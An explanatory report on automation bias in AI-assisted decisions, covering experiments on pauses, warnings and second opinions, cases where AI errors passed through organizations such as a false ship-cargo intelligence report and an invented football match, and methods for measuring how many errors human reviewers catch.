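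The arrangement therefore reduces underreliance but lets more AI errors through. It was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. By these figures, it does better on average if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. But with a 90% accurate AI, the advantage would disappear if the mistakes the arrangement added were each more than about eight times as harmful as those it prevented.

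A station should not let a vote overrule an officer who has found batteries on page 41. When a document can settle the matter, the second person should open it.

The study is also weaker evidence for judging first than *Judge first, then ask* suggests, because in at least two of the ten datasets the people who received advice had already given their own answer. The arrangement differs from theirs because the person whose answer is in dispute does not make the final decision.

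The benefit of a second person depends heavily on that person's skill. Berger and colleagues divided people in five of the datasets into thirds by their accuracy without AI. Compared with using AI advice, people in the weakest third did 17 points better when the second person came from the strongest third, but about 1 point worse when the second person came from the weakest. Senior staff are therefore best used to settle disagreements, which arose in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

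The arrangement also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second opinion from one of them was little better than a guess. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case, so an office still needs to check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

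### Delaying or withholding the answer

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer before seeing them.

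When the AI was wrong, people who had to wait for its suggestion, click to see it or answer before seeing it picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for people with no AI. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72% to about 67%. People caught more bad suggestions but followed fewer good ones. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

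Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them again, though neither difference was statistically significant. But the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An office that used a satisfaction survey to choose a design could therefore reject the one that helps users catch more errors. Users may also come to dislike the forcing designs more over time, since the experiment lasted about 15 minutes and a clerk might face the same pause fifty times a day.

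Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the advice was wrong, the share of them who still found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became better at the simpler task of identifying the ingredient.

Pausing before every answer also delays the correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason tried intervening only when users' trust in the AI seemed too high or too low. Their participants, who were lay people answering science questions or doctors making diagnoses, rated their trust after each of 30 problems. Pauses reduced overreliance when trust was high, but did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. Explanations could address both problems. Giving participants reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced inappropriate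 reliance by up to 38%.

Each condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and participants learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens at work. The researchers tried to infer trust from how people used the system but could not do it accurately enough, so a real assistant would have to keep asking its users how much they trusted it.

Copying may be a sign of overreliance that is easier to monitor. *Judge first, then ask* describes a study of 77 people who worked with an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. People who let the errors through pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the result.

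### Adapting the help to the user

Buçinca and colleagues later built a system that decides how much help to show. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the work, which appeared in a journal in 2026. Participants chose exercises for fictitious patients, and for each patient the system could show the AI's answer with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer the answer on request, or give no help. It chose among these options using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from past results which action works best.

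In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants who used the version designed for accuracy made better decisions than those who always saw the AI's answer. In many cases they also did better than either people or the AI working alone.

This result probably overstates what such a system could do in an office. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a manuscript of the study, the researchers told the system whether each of the AI's answers was correct, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A system with that information can withhold advice exactly when the advice is wrong, but an office that had it would not need anyone to check. In practice, the system would have to use the AI's stated confidence, which doesn't reveal many errors.

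Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who dislike effortful thinking rarely asked for the AI's answer when they had to request it. Showing the answer only on request may therefore have nearly the same effect on them as not offering it, which prevents overreliance but also makes them miss good advice.

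### Warnings about errors

Adding a warning takes almost no effort and leaves the work unchanged. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Matute, a psychologist at the University of Deusto in Spain, also co-wrote the study by Agudo and colleagues.

In the first experiment, 175 students classified 60 images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labeled 50 of the images correctly and 10 wrongly, and all 10 errors involved samples with the same proportion of dark cells. The researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy.

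Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its errors more often as the task went on, while the other students' error rates stayed fairly steady. In the second half of the task, students who were told "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes on the mislabeled samples than those who were told nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize errors than accuracy. But the students who were told "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who were told "80% correct", so the evidence for giving a figure is stronger than the evidence for choosing one wording over the other.

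The warning may have helped because a figure given at the start kept the risk in students' minds while they worked. It does not seem to have corrected a false belief. Students who received no warning later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other students' estimates of 27% and 35%. These students knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but followed it anyway.

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it, as Vicente and Matute found in an earlier study. In the new study's first experiment, the students classified another 25 samples without the AI, and the warnings made no significant difference to their errors on these. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general message about possible errors and biases did make people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

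The third experiment included people who worked without AI throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

These tasks favored the warning because the evidence was in the same picture as the AI's label. A warned participant only had to look again, while a warned duty officer has to find page 41. The first experiment also focused on samples the AI got wrong, so it doesn't show whether warned people rejected more correct answers. A single session can't show whether a message still works after a user has seen it every day for a year.

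An office can make its warning more useful by using its own audit results. A warning such as "One summary in ten contains an error, most often missing cargo" gives an officer something to look for, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

### Why training has not been enough

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, errors in the advice lowered physicians' scores even though all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

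One likely reason is that a course teaches people that an assistant can be wrong, but a plausible error doesn't prompt them to use what they learned. In the experiment that recorded which pages people visited, knowledge of chatbots didn't make them check more either. Limited time may also have kept the physicians from checking. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which measures at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about their biases. The later trial by Qazi's team fits this pattern, since a confidence display improved the scores of physicians who already had AI training.

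In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a case to diagnose. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26.

Among the students whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter became less accurate, even though they had just heard the lecture and had committed to their own ranking first. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that it had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. The exercise had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the lecture contributed. The researchers recommend adding a discussion with teachers afterward.

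Training in a specific procedure may work better than general lessons about AI. Lateral reading, for example, gives users exact steps to follow when they come across an unfamiliar source. Officers at a coastguard station could practice by searching old cargo files for cargo that the summaries omit, then seeing what they missed. They rarely get this kind of feedback in ordinary work, where they may never find out that a summary they accepted was wrong.

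### What AI help does to unaided skill

People who rely on an assistant may gradually lose the skill they need to check it. In the formula for final accuracy, this would lower h, the user's accuracy without the assistant, and probably also the detection rate.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a 2026 MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving.

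The effect seemed to depend on how the chatbot helped. Direct answers were more likely to foster reliance. Guiding questions and deep probing were both associated with better unaided detection later, although guiding questions slowed people down at the time. In deep probing, the chatbot gently argues with a user who is moving away from the right answer.

The study was small and used only about 50 news items. It found only a correlation between conversational style and later skill, which does not prove that questions build skill. Deep probing is also risky outside the laboratory, where a chatbot that is wrong would argue the user out of a right answer.

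*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, these improved people's decisions without AI help more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did, with no loss of accuracy during the task. For instance, an assistant could tell the officer, "You may expect the 5-tonne limit to apply to each consignment, but it applies to the whole ship."

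Skill still seems harder to improve than immediate accuracy. In the exercise experiments, Buçinca and colleagues also tested a version of their system designed to help people learn. Compared with the version designed for accuracy, it improved learning in only one of the two experiments, and only for people who dislike effortful thinking.

An office that wants to preserve its staff's skills can have them do some cases without the assistant. The results would also give it an up-to-date figure for h and show whether unaided accuracy was falling.

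### Which measure suits which work

The best choice depends mainly on whether the user would have formed an independent judgment anyway.

| Work | Suitable measure | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an image or short case | Person and AI judge separately; a skilled colleague settles disagreements | A second judgment in 20–49% of cases |
| Using a summary in place of a long file | List what the summary must cover, then check those points in the file | A few minutes; rests on reasoning more than on trials |
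| Accepting an answer that could be dangerous if wrong | A pause or a required answer before the AI's appears | Irritation and more rejected right answers |
| Frequent decisions that are easy to reverse | A short warning based on the office's own audit | Weak protection |
| Work by trainees | Questions and contrastive explanations, with some cases done unaided | Slower work |

For some tasks, some of these measures can take up all the time the assistant saves. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read a cargo file, but only 10 to read the assistant's summary and check its main claims. Reading the whole file first to judge independently would use up the entire 30-minute saving. Spending three minutes writing a list would use up a tenth of it, and a 30-second pause would use up less than 2%.

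Separate judgments, by contrast, mainly improve accuracy. If each judgment takes five minutes and a third of cases need a second one, the extra work averages about 1.7 minutes per case. With the 4.45-percentage-point gain that Berger and colleagues found, each additional right decision takes about 37 minutes of extra work. That is worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for sorting customer reviews. An office that already has two people judge every case would save time, since it would need only 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments per case.

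An office can reserve pauses and second opinions for answers where the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of checking, and let staff use the assistant freely for formatting and routine drafts.

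## Keeping a wrong answer from passing down a chain of people

The measures described so far work best when readers know that an AI produced the answer. In many organizations, the first user turns the answer into a report and sends it on, and later readers can't tell which parts came from a chatbot. This is how an invented cargo nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and how an invented football match helped support a ban on visiting fans in England. A much deadlier error, the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, seems to have come from old data, which calls for a different kind of check.

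### How an error gains authority

A person who reads an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot. Once an analyst has pasted it into a standard template under an official heading, the next reader can't see where it came from and reasonably assumes the analyst has examined the evidence. Łysoń (2026), in *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko*, calls this a kind of "authority laundering".

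Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. An analyst who checks as well as the user in the earlier examples stops 16 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, then sends on the other 939 as reports. Of these, 84, or about 9%, are wrong. If 2% of the reports the analyst writes without AI are wrong, a recipient who can't tell the two kinds apart, and so expects 2% from both, will underestimate the error rate of the AI-based reports by a factor of more than four.

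The error rate can change whether a check seems worth making. If a check costs £10 and reveals 80% of errors, it pays for itself at a 2% error rate only when a mistake would cost more than £625. At a 9% error rate, the threshold is about £140.

Further hand-overs can make one answer look like several. If a briefing cites the report and a plan cites the briefing, a commander who reads all three may count three sources. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a related concern that AI used across the wider nuclear weapons system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Having a human make the final decision does not remove that risk.

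### The Chinese ship

The best-known example happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, and became public on September 18, 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Maritime Executive, in *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, retrace the sequence of events. The last column of the table adds a check that someone could have made at each step.

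| Step | What reportedly happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest | Read the manifest itself |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program | Ask which document or intercept identifies the parts, and open it |
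| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the form of a standard intelligence report | Mark what the AI had contributed, and have a colleague compare the report with the evidence |
| Circulation | The report went around the military, and commanders treated it as accurate | Ask for evidence that did not come from the report |
| Preparation | Armed personnel got ready to board, with aircraft already in the air | Review the raw intelligence before sending anyone |
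| Discovery | Officials looked more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation | This check worked |

This account relies entirely on sources CNN did not name, and some details have less support than others. In the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and Łysoń notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

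The military has not publicly confirmed the account. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN, but Schuler reports that they did not respond. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

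Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports add no confirmation. One retelling contains a new mistake. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN wrote that the analyst had put the report together and that officials discovered AI had generated it.

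IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter is not separate evidence either, because it cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential" hallucination, although one of the three, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than the public does.

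If CNN's account is right, the error passed through at least four stages before anyone caught it. Łysoń observes that people were involved throughout: someone asked the question, someone sent the report, others prepared the operation and others stopped it. Whether the case is reassuring depends on what prompted the closer look. If reviewing the raw intelligence is a routine step before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If the review happened only because one official was suspicious, the next error may get through. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

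The claim itself was also a reason to check, because very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical example, 10 ships in 10,000 carry such parts, and a chatbot correctly flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other ships, or about 100. The chatbot is right about 99% of the ships, but only about one in 12 of those it flags is carrying such parts. The same arithmetic applies to any rare and alarming finding.

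### The football match that never took place

Official inquiries have established much more about the second case. On November 6, 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had classified the match as high risk and given a written assessment to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the local authority on safety at sports grounds. The assessment mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The visiting fans were not allowed to attend.

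The Home Secretary had already ordered an inspection of how police forces advise such groups. The police inspectorate gave an update on the Birmingham match in its letter of January 14, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (HMICFRS, 2026). The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the assessment (The National, 2026). One was the West Ham match, which came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

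The force gave Parliament the wrong explanation of where the match had come from. The Home Affairs Committee, which held a short inquiry into the ban, took evidence from the force twice. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that the force had used AI and blamed a Google search, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Guildford then wrote to the committee to apologize. In the letter, he corrected evidence that he and an assistant chief constable had given and named Copilot as the source of the "erroneous result", according to Sky Sports.

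Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that another interviewee from the force did know that the match came from a Copilot search, and plainly told inspectors so. The assessment evidently didn't make this clear, so senior officers had to trace the claim after the decision. A note beside the claim would have spared them that work and might have led an earlier reader to question it.

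The author, a supervisor or a member of the advisory group could also have checked for the match in a minute or two, because professional football clubs' results are public. According to LBC, the committee criticized the force for "confirmation bias" and for failing to do "even basic due diligence". People who already expect trouble from a group of fans have little reason to look up a match that seems to confirm their expectation.

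Copilot was not solely to blame for the ban. Without the invented match, the assessment would still have contained seven errors, including an overstated number of Dutch police officers at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam and claims that the fans had links to the Israeli army. The advisory group might well have made the same recommendation. Labels on AI-generated text would not have helped with errors that people introduced themselves.

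### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators consider American forces likely responsible. The main failure seems to have happened before any AI was involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting on what went wrong.

The US military had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. According to the New York Times, the imagery was seven years old.

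The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

AI's role in the strike is uncertain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. That doesn't show that Claude suggested the school, or that a person working without AI would have rejected it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September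 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

If an AI did propose the school, it may have repeated the database accurately, and a reviewer who checked the proposal against the database would then have found no discrepancy. Catching the Minab error required evidence from outside the database, such as recent imagery or the analyst's note. In the ship case, opening the manifest would probably have exposed the mistake.

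The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Some targeting experts think AI could help, for example by comparing each target with public maps and sending any discrepancy to a person.

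### Why two readers of one summary are not two checks

Organizations often respond to an error by adding another reviewer. This helps little if the new reviewer reads the same summary as the first, because some errors can't be detected from the summary alone. For example, if the summary omits the batteries mentioned on page 41 of the source document, neither reviewer can tell that they are missing.

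Let v be the share of errors that a careful reader could detect from the summary alone, perhaps because two figures conflict, and d the share of those that each reader notices. If n people read the summary independently, the share of errors that at least one of them catches is:

v[1 − (1 − d)ⁿ]

This can't exceed v, however many people read it. Suppose v is 30%, d is 60%, and a person who works from the original file notices 60% of errors of every kind.

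| Reviewers | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| One person reads the summary | 18% |
| Two people read the summary | 25% |
| Ten people read the summary | 30% |
| One person works from the file | 60% |
| One person reads the summary and another works from the file | 67% |

In this example, one person with the file catches twice as many errors as ten people with the summary. The real figures will vary between offices, but an office can estimate v, the share of errors someone could notice without opening the file, by having reviewers mark those errors during an audit.

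Even the two readers of the summary may catch less than 25%, because the formula applies only if neither influences the other. A second reader who sees a colleague's signature may take it as evidence that the report is sound, and the first may read less carefully knowing that someone else will check it. It therefore helps to hide the first reader's verdict from the second until both have finished.

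Working from the file also doesn't guarantee an independent check. The staff who reviewed the Minab site over the years seem to have used the same outdated record. When a decision could lead to deaths, the second reader needs at least one source that the first did not use. For instance, one coastguard officer could read the cargo list while a colleague phones the port of loading.

### Safeguards and what they cost

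Four safeguards follow from these cases. The table gives a judgment of where each would probably have helped, based on the public accounts.

| Safeguard | Chinese ship | Football match | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label stating what the AI did | Yes | Yes, for the invented match | Unclear |
| A link to the source that stays with the claim | Yes | Yes | Only if it showed the age of the data |
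| A second reader who starts from the raw material | Yes | Yes | Only with newer evidence |
| A higher standard before irreversible action | Yes; a late check stopped the boarding | Yes | Probably, if it had required fresh evidence |

**Labels.** A label takes seconds to add, but "AI-assisted" is too vague to be useful. In the ship case, an AI both identified the cargo and formatted the report, and only the first use called for a check of the evidence. A better label would have been "A chatbot identified the cargo; nobody has compared this with the manifest." Labels can also lead readers to reject sound work because an AI helped with it. Once nearly every document carries the same label, readers will probably stop noticing it.

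**Source links.** When someone copies a claim into another document, the link to its source and the source's date should go with it. This takes more work than a label, because staff have to maintain the links and the software in different offices has to preserve them. Some recipients may not have permission to open secret sources. In that case, the sender can name someone who has permission and has compared the claim with the source.

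**A second reader.** In the earlier example, an officer needed 40 minutes to read a cargo file in full, so a complete second reading would take another 40 minutes per ship. It is faster to give the second reader the file and only the question on which the decision depends, such as "What is in these containers?", without the first reader's answer. Answering that question may take five minutes. This won't catch errors elsewhere in the report, but most of those would not change the decision.

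The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain officials should be before acting. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the report is true and does harm H if it is false. If P is the chance that the report is true, acting is better than doing nothing when P·B > (1 − P)·H, or P > H/(B + H). If boarding the wrong ship would do nine times as much harm as boarding the right one would do good, the officials should be more than 90% sure. Reaching that certainty takes time, and officials sometimes miss an opportunity as a result. If the Chinese ship had been carrying parts for nuclear weapons, a long check could have let it deliver them.

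The standard can be lower for steps that are easy to reverse. Preparing a boarding team while someone examines the intelligence saves time if the report is true and wastes fuel and staff time if it is false. By this reasoning, forces in the ship case could get ready before the evidence was fully checked. The mistake was that the close look at the evidence apparently began so late that little time remained to stop them.

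### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, policing and border control. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

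The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness is a modest requirement, because general training and knowledge of chatbots have done little to make people check. Two other provisions are more concrete. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act doesn't require the two to use different evidence, so both could look at the same misleading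 pair of photographs.

The Act would not have governed any of the three cases, because it excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes and does not bind a British police force. According to Schuler, the US military's own principles require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and their users to exercise proper judgment. The senators' letter calls for standards under which no circulated intelligence product contains an AI-generated error. No office can guarantee that or prove it by sampling, so a rule about which checks must come before circulation would be easier to enforce.

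Professional rules generally make the person who signs a document responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. In US federal courts, Rule 11 treats a lawyer's signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an English case from 2025, a solicitor used legal research that the client had done with the help of AI tools, without checking it. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court held that the solicitor should have checked them, even though the errors had come from the client.

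Senior officers can also be held responsible after they leave the job. According to Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*, the Independent Office for Police Conduct is investigating Guildford, who has since left the force, for possible gross misconduct. It is also investigating three other officers.

### Responsibility without time to check

A serious objection to such rules is that they protect nobody if the responsible person lacks the time or means to check. Their signature then mainly determines who is blamed. If one reviewer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they would have about 86 seconds for each. An hour of independent review per target would take 125 eight-hour shifts. US Central Command did review targets before the war began, so its staff did not have to do all of this on the first day. But the Decoder cites a warning in the Wall Street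 Journal that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has a similar gap. The GAO found that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told the GAO that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

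The objection is strongest against rules that place all the responsibility on the last person to sign. Responsibility can still be useful. Le and Kunz found that people who feel accountable for checking tend to be less complacent. An organization that has to answer for its errors also has a reason to pay for checks.

One remedy is to make the people who set the workload responsible too. In the *Al-Haroun* judgment, which covered two cases of invented citations, the High Court said that leaders in the legal profession, such as managing partners, must take practical and effective measures to prevent such errors. At a coastguard station, the manager could record how many summaries each officer must approve in a shift and how long a proper check takes. If an officer has 60 summaries to approve in an eight-hour shift and each check takes 10 minutes, at least 12 will not be properly checked.

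The officer should be able to mark those 12 as unchecked without penalty, so that whoever receives one knows nobody has opened the file.

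## Testing whether reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers can sign or edit a document without finding its errors. An organization can measure how many errors they catch by comparing the assistant's raw output with the final version, or by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. In both kinds of test, reviewers have missed many errors, though they catch some types far more often than others.

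### Comparing the draft with the final version

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, on average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts that contained them. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of those drafts unedited. These figures imply that they edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without correcting the error.

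To measure detection properly, an office has to save the assistant's output before anyone edits it. An auditor compares this copy with the source, lists its errors, and checks which ones remain in the signed version. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer removed. The auditor also records correct statements that the reviewer deleted or made wrong, to calculate the false rejection rate. The detection rate may be slightly too high, since a reviewer who shortens a paragraph can remove an error without noticing it.

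*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 preprint about a trial at a pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either discharge papers that staff assembled from a standard template or papers drafted by an AI model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%, 95% confidence interval about 61% to 93%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%, about 13% to 48%). Counting edited drafts would show that clinicians changed 83% of them, but not that 20 of these 44 errors remained.

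The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real despite the small numbers. The uncertainty is larger, though, if one doctor reviewed several of the drafts or the same abbreviation recurred.

The surviving errors may have done little harm. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well. But with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of serious discrepancies could be as high as 5%.

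### Why some errors are easier to see

The doctor can often check an unsupported addition against memory, having just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the draft no longer contains the original letters. For example, "D/C antibiotics" in a note could mean "discharge on antibiotics" or "discontinue antibiotics". Both make sense, so a doctor who reads only the draft has no reason to suspect that the note was ambiguous.

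Omissions are even harder to notice. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers studying AI-written consultation notes should track such errors after the clinician signs the note, into referrals, orders and later notes.

Review can work well when errors are easy to notice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is probably easier to spot than a fluent false statement.

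### Tests with known errors

The other way to measure detection is to give reviewers material with errors that the testers already know about. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that gave junior clinicians medical information generated by GPT-4o in simulated patient encounters. They caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations, which the earlier examples round to 16%. Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose.

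Of these clinicians, 13% caught no hallucinations, but they may have been as careful as the rest. If each clinician had seen 12 hallucinations and had a 15.8% chance of catching each one, about 13% would have caught none by chance.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, tested 137 trainees in general practice at four centers in China. The trainees judged GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions, half of which were wrong, and could not look anything up. The paper counts accepting a right answer as a "hit", so its figures are converted here to rejection rates. The typical trainee rejected 26% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. Average accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

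The trainees had to give a verdict on every answer, which prompts people to look for mistakes, and the two studies used different material. The trainees' higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that they were better reviewers than the junior clinicians. Reviewers missed most of the errors in both studies.

Zhou and colleagues also report that more frequent users of AI judged its answers more strictly, but their own data suggest the opposite. People who had not used AI made up 61% of the stricter group and only 32% of the lenient one. The stricter group had only 18 trainees, so the study is weak evidence either way.

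### Seeing errors and being ready to object

A reviewer can reject more wrong answers by getting better at recognizing them or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some right answers arouse more than some wrong ones.

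Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and right items, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily. If H is the detection rate and F the false rejection rate:

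d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct items therefore has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and a c of −½(0.25 − 1.28), or about 0.5.

The table compares this reviewer, A, with three others. The last two columns assume 1,000 items, 50 of them wrong.

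| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right items rejected | d′ | c | Number of errors caught | Number of right items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 95 |
| B | 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0 | 39 | 209 |
| C | 90% | 39% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 45 | about 370 |
| D | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 30 | 38 |

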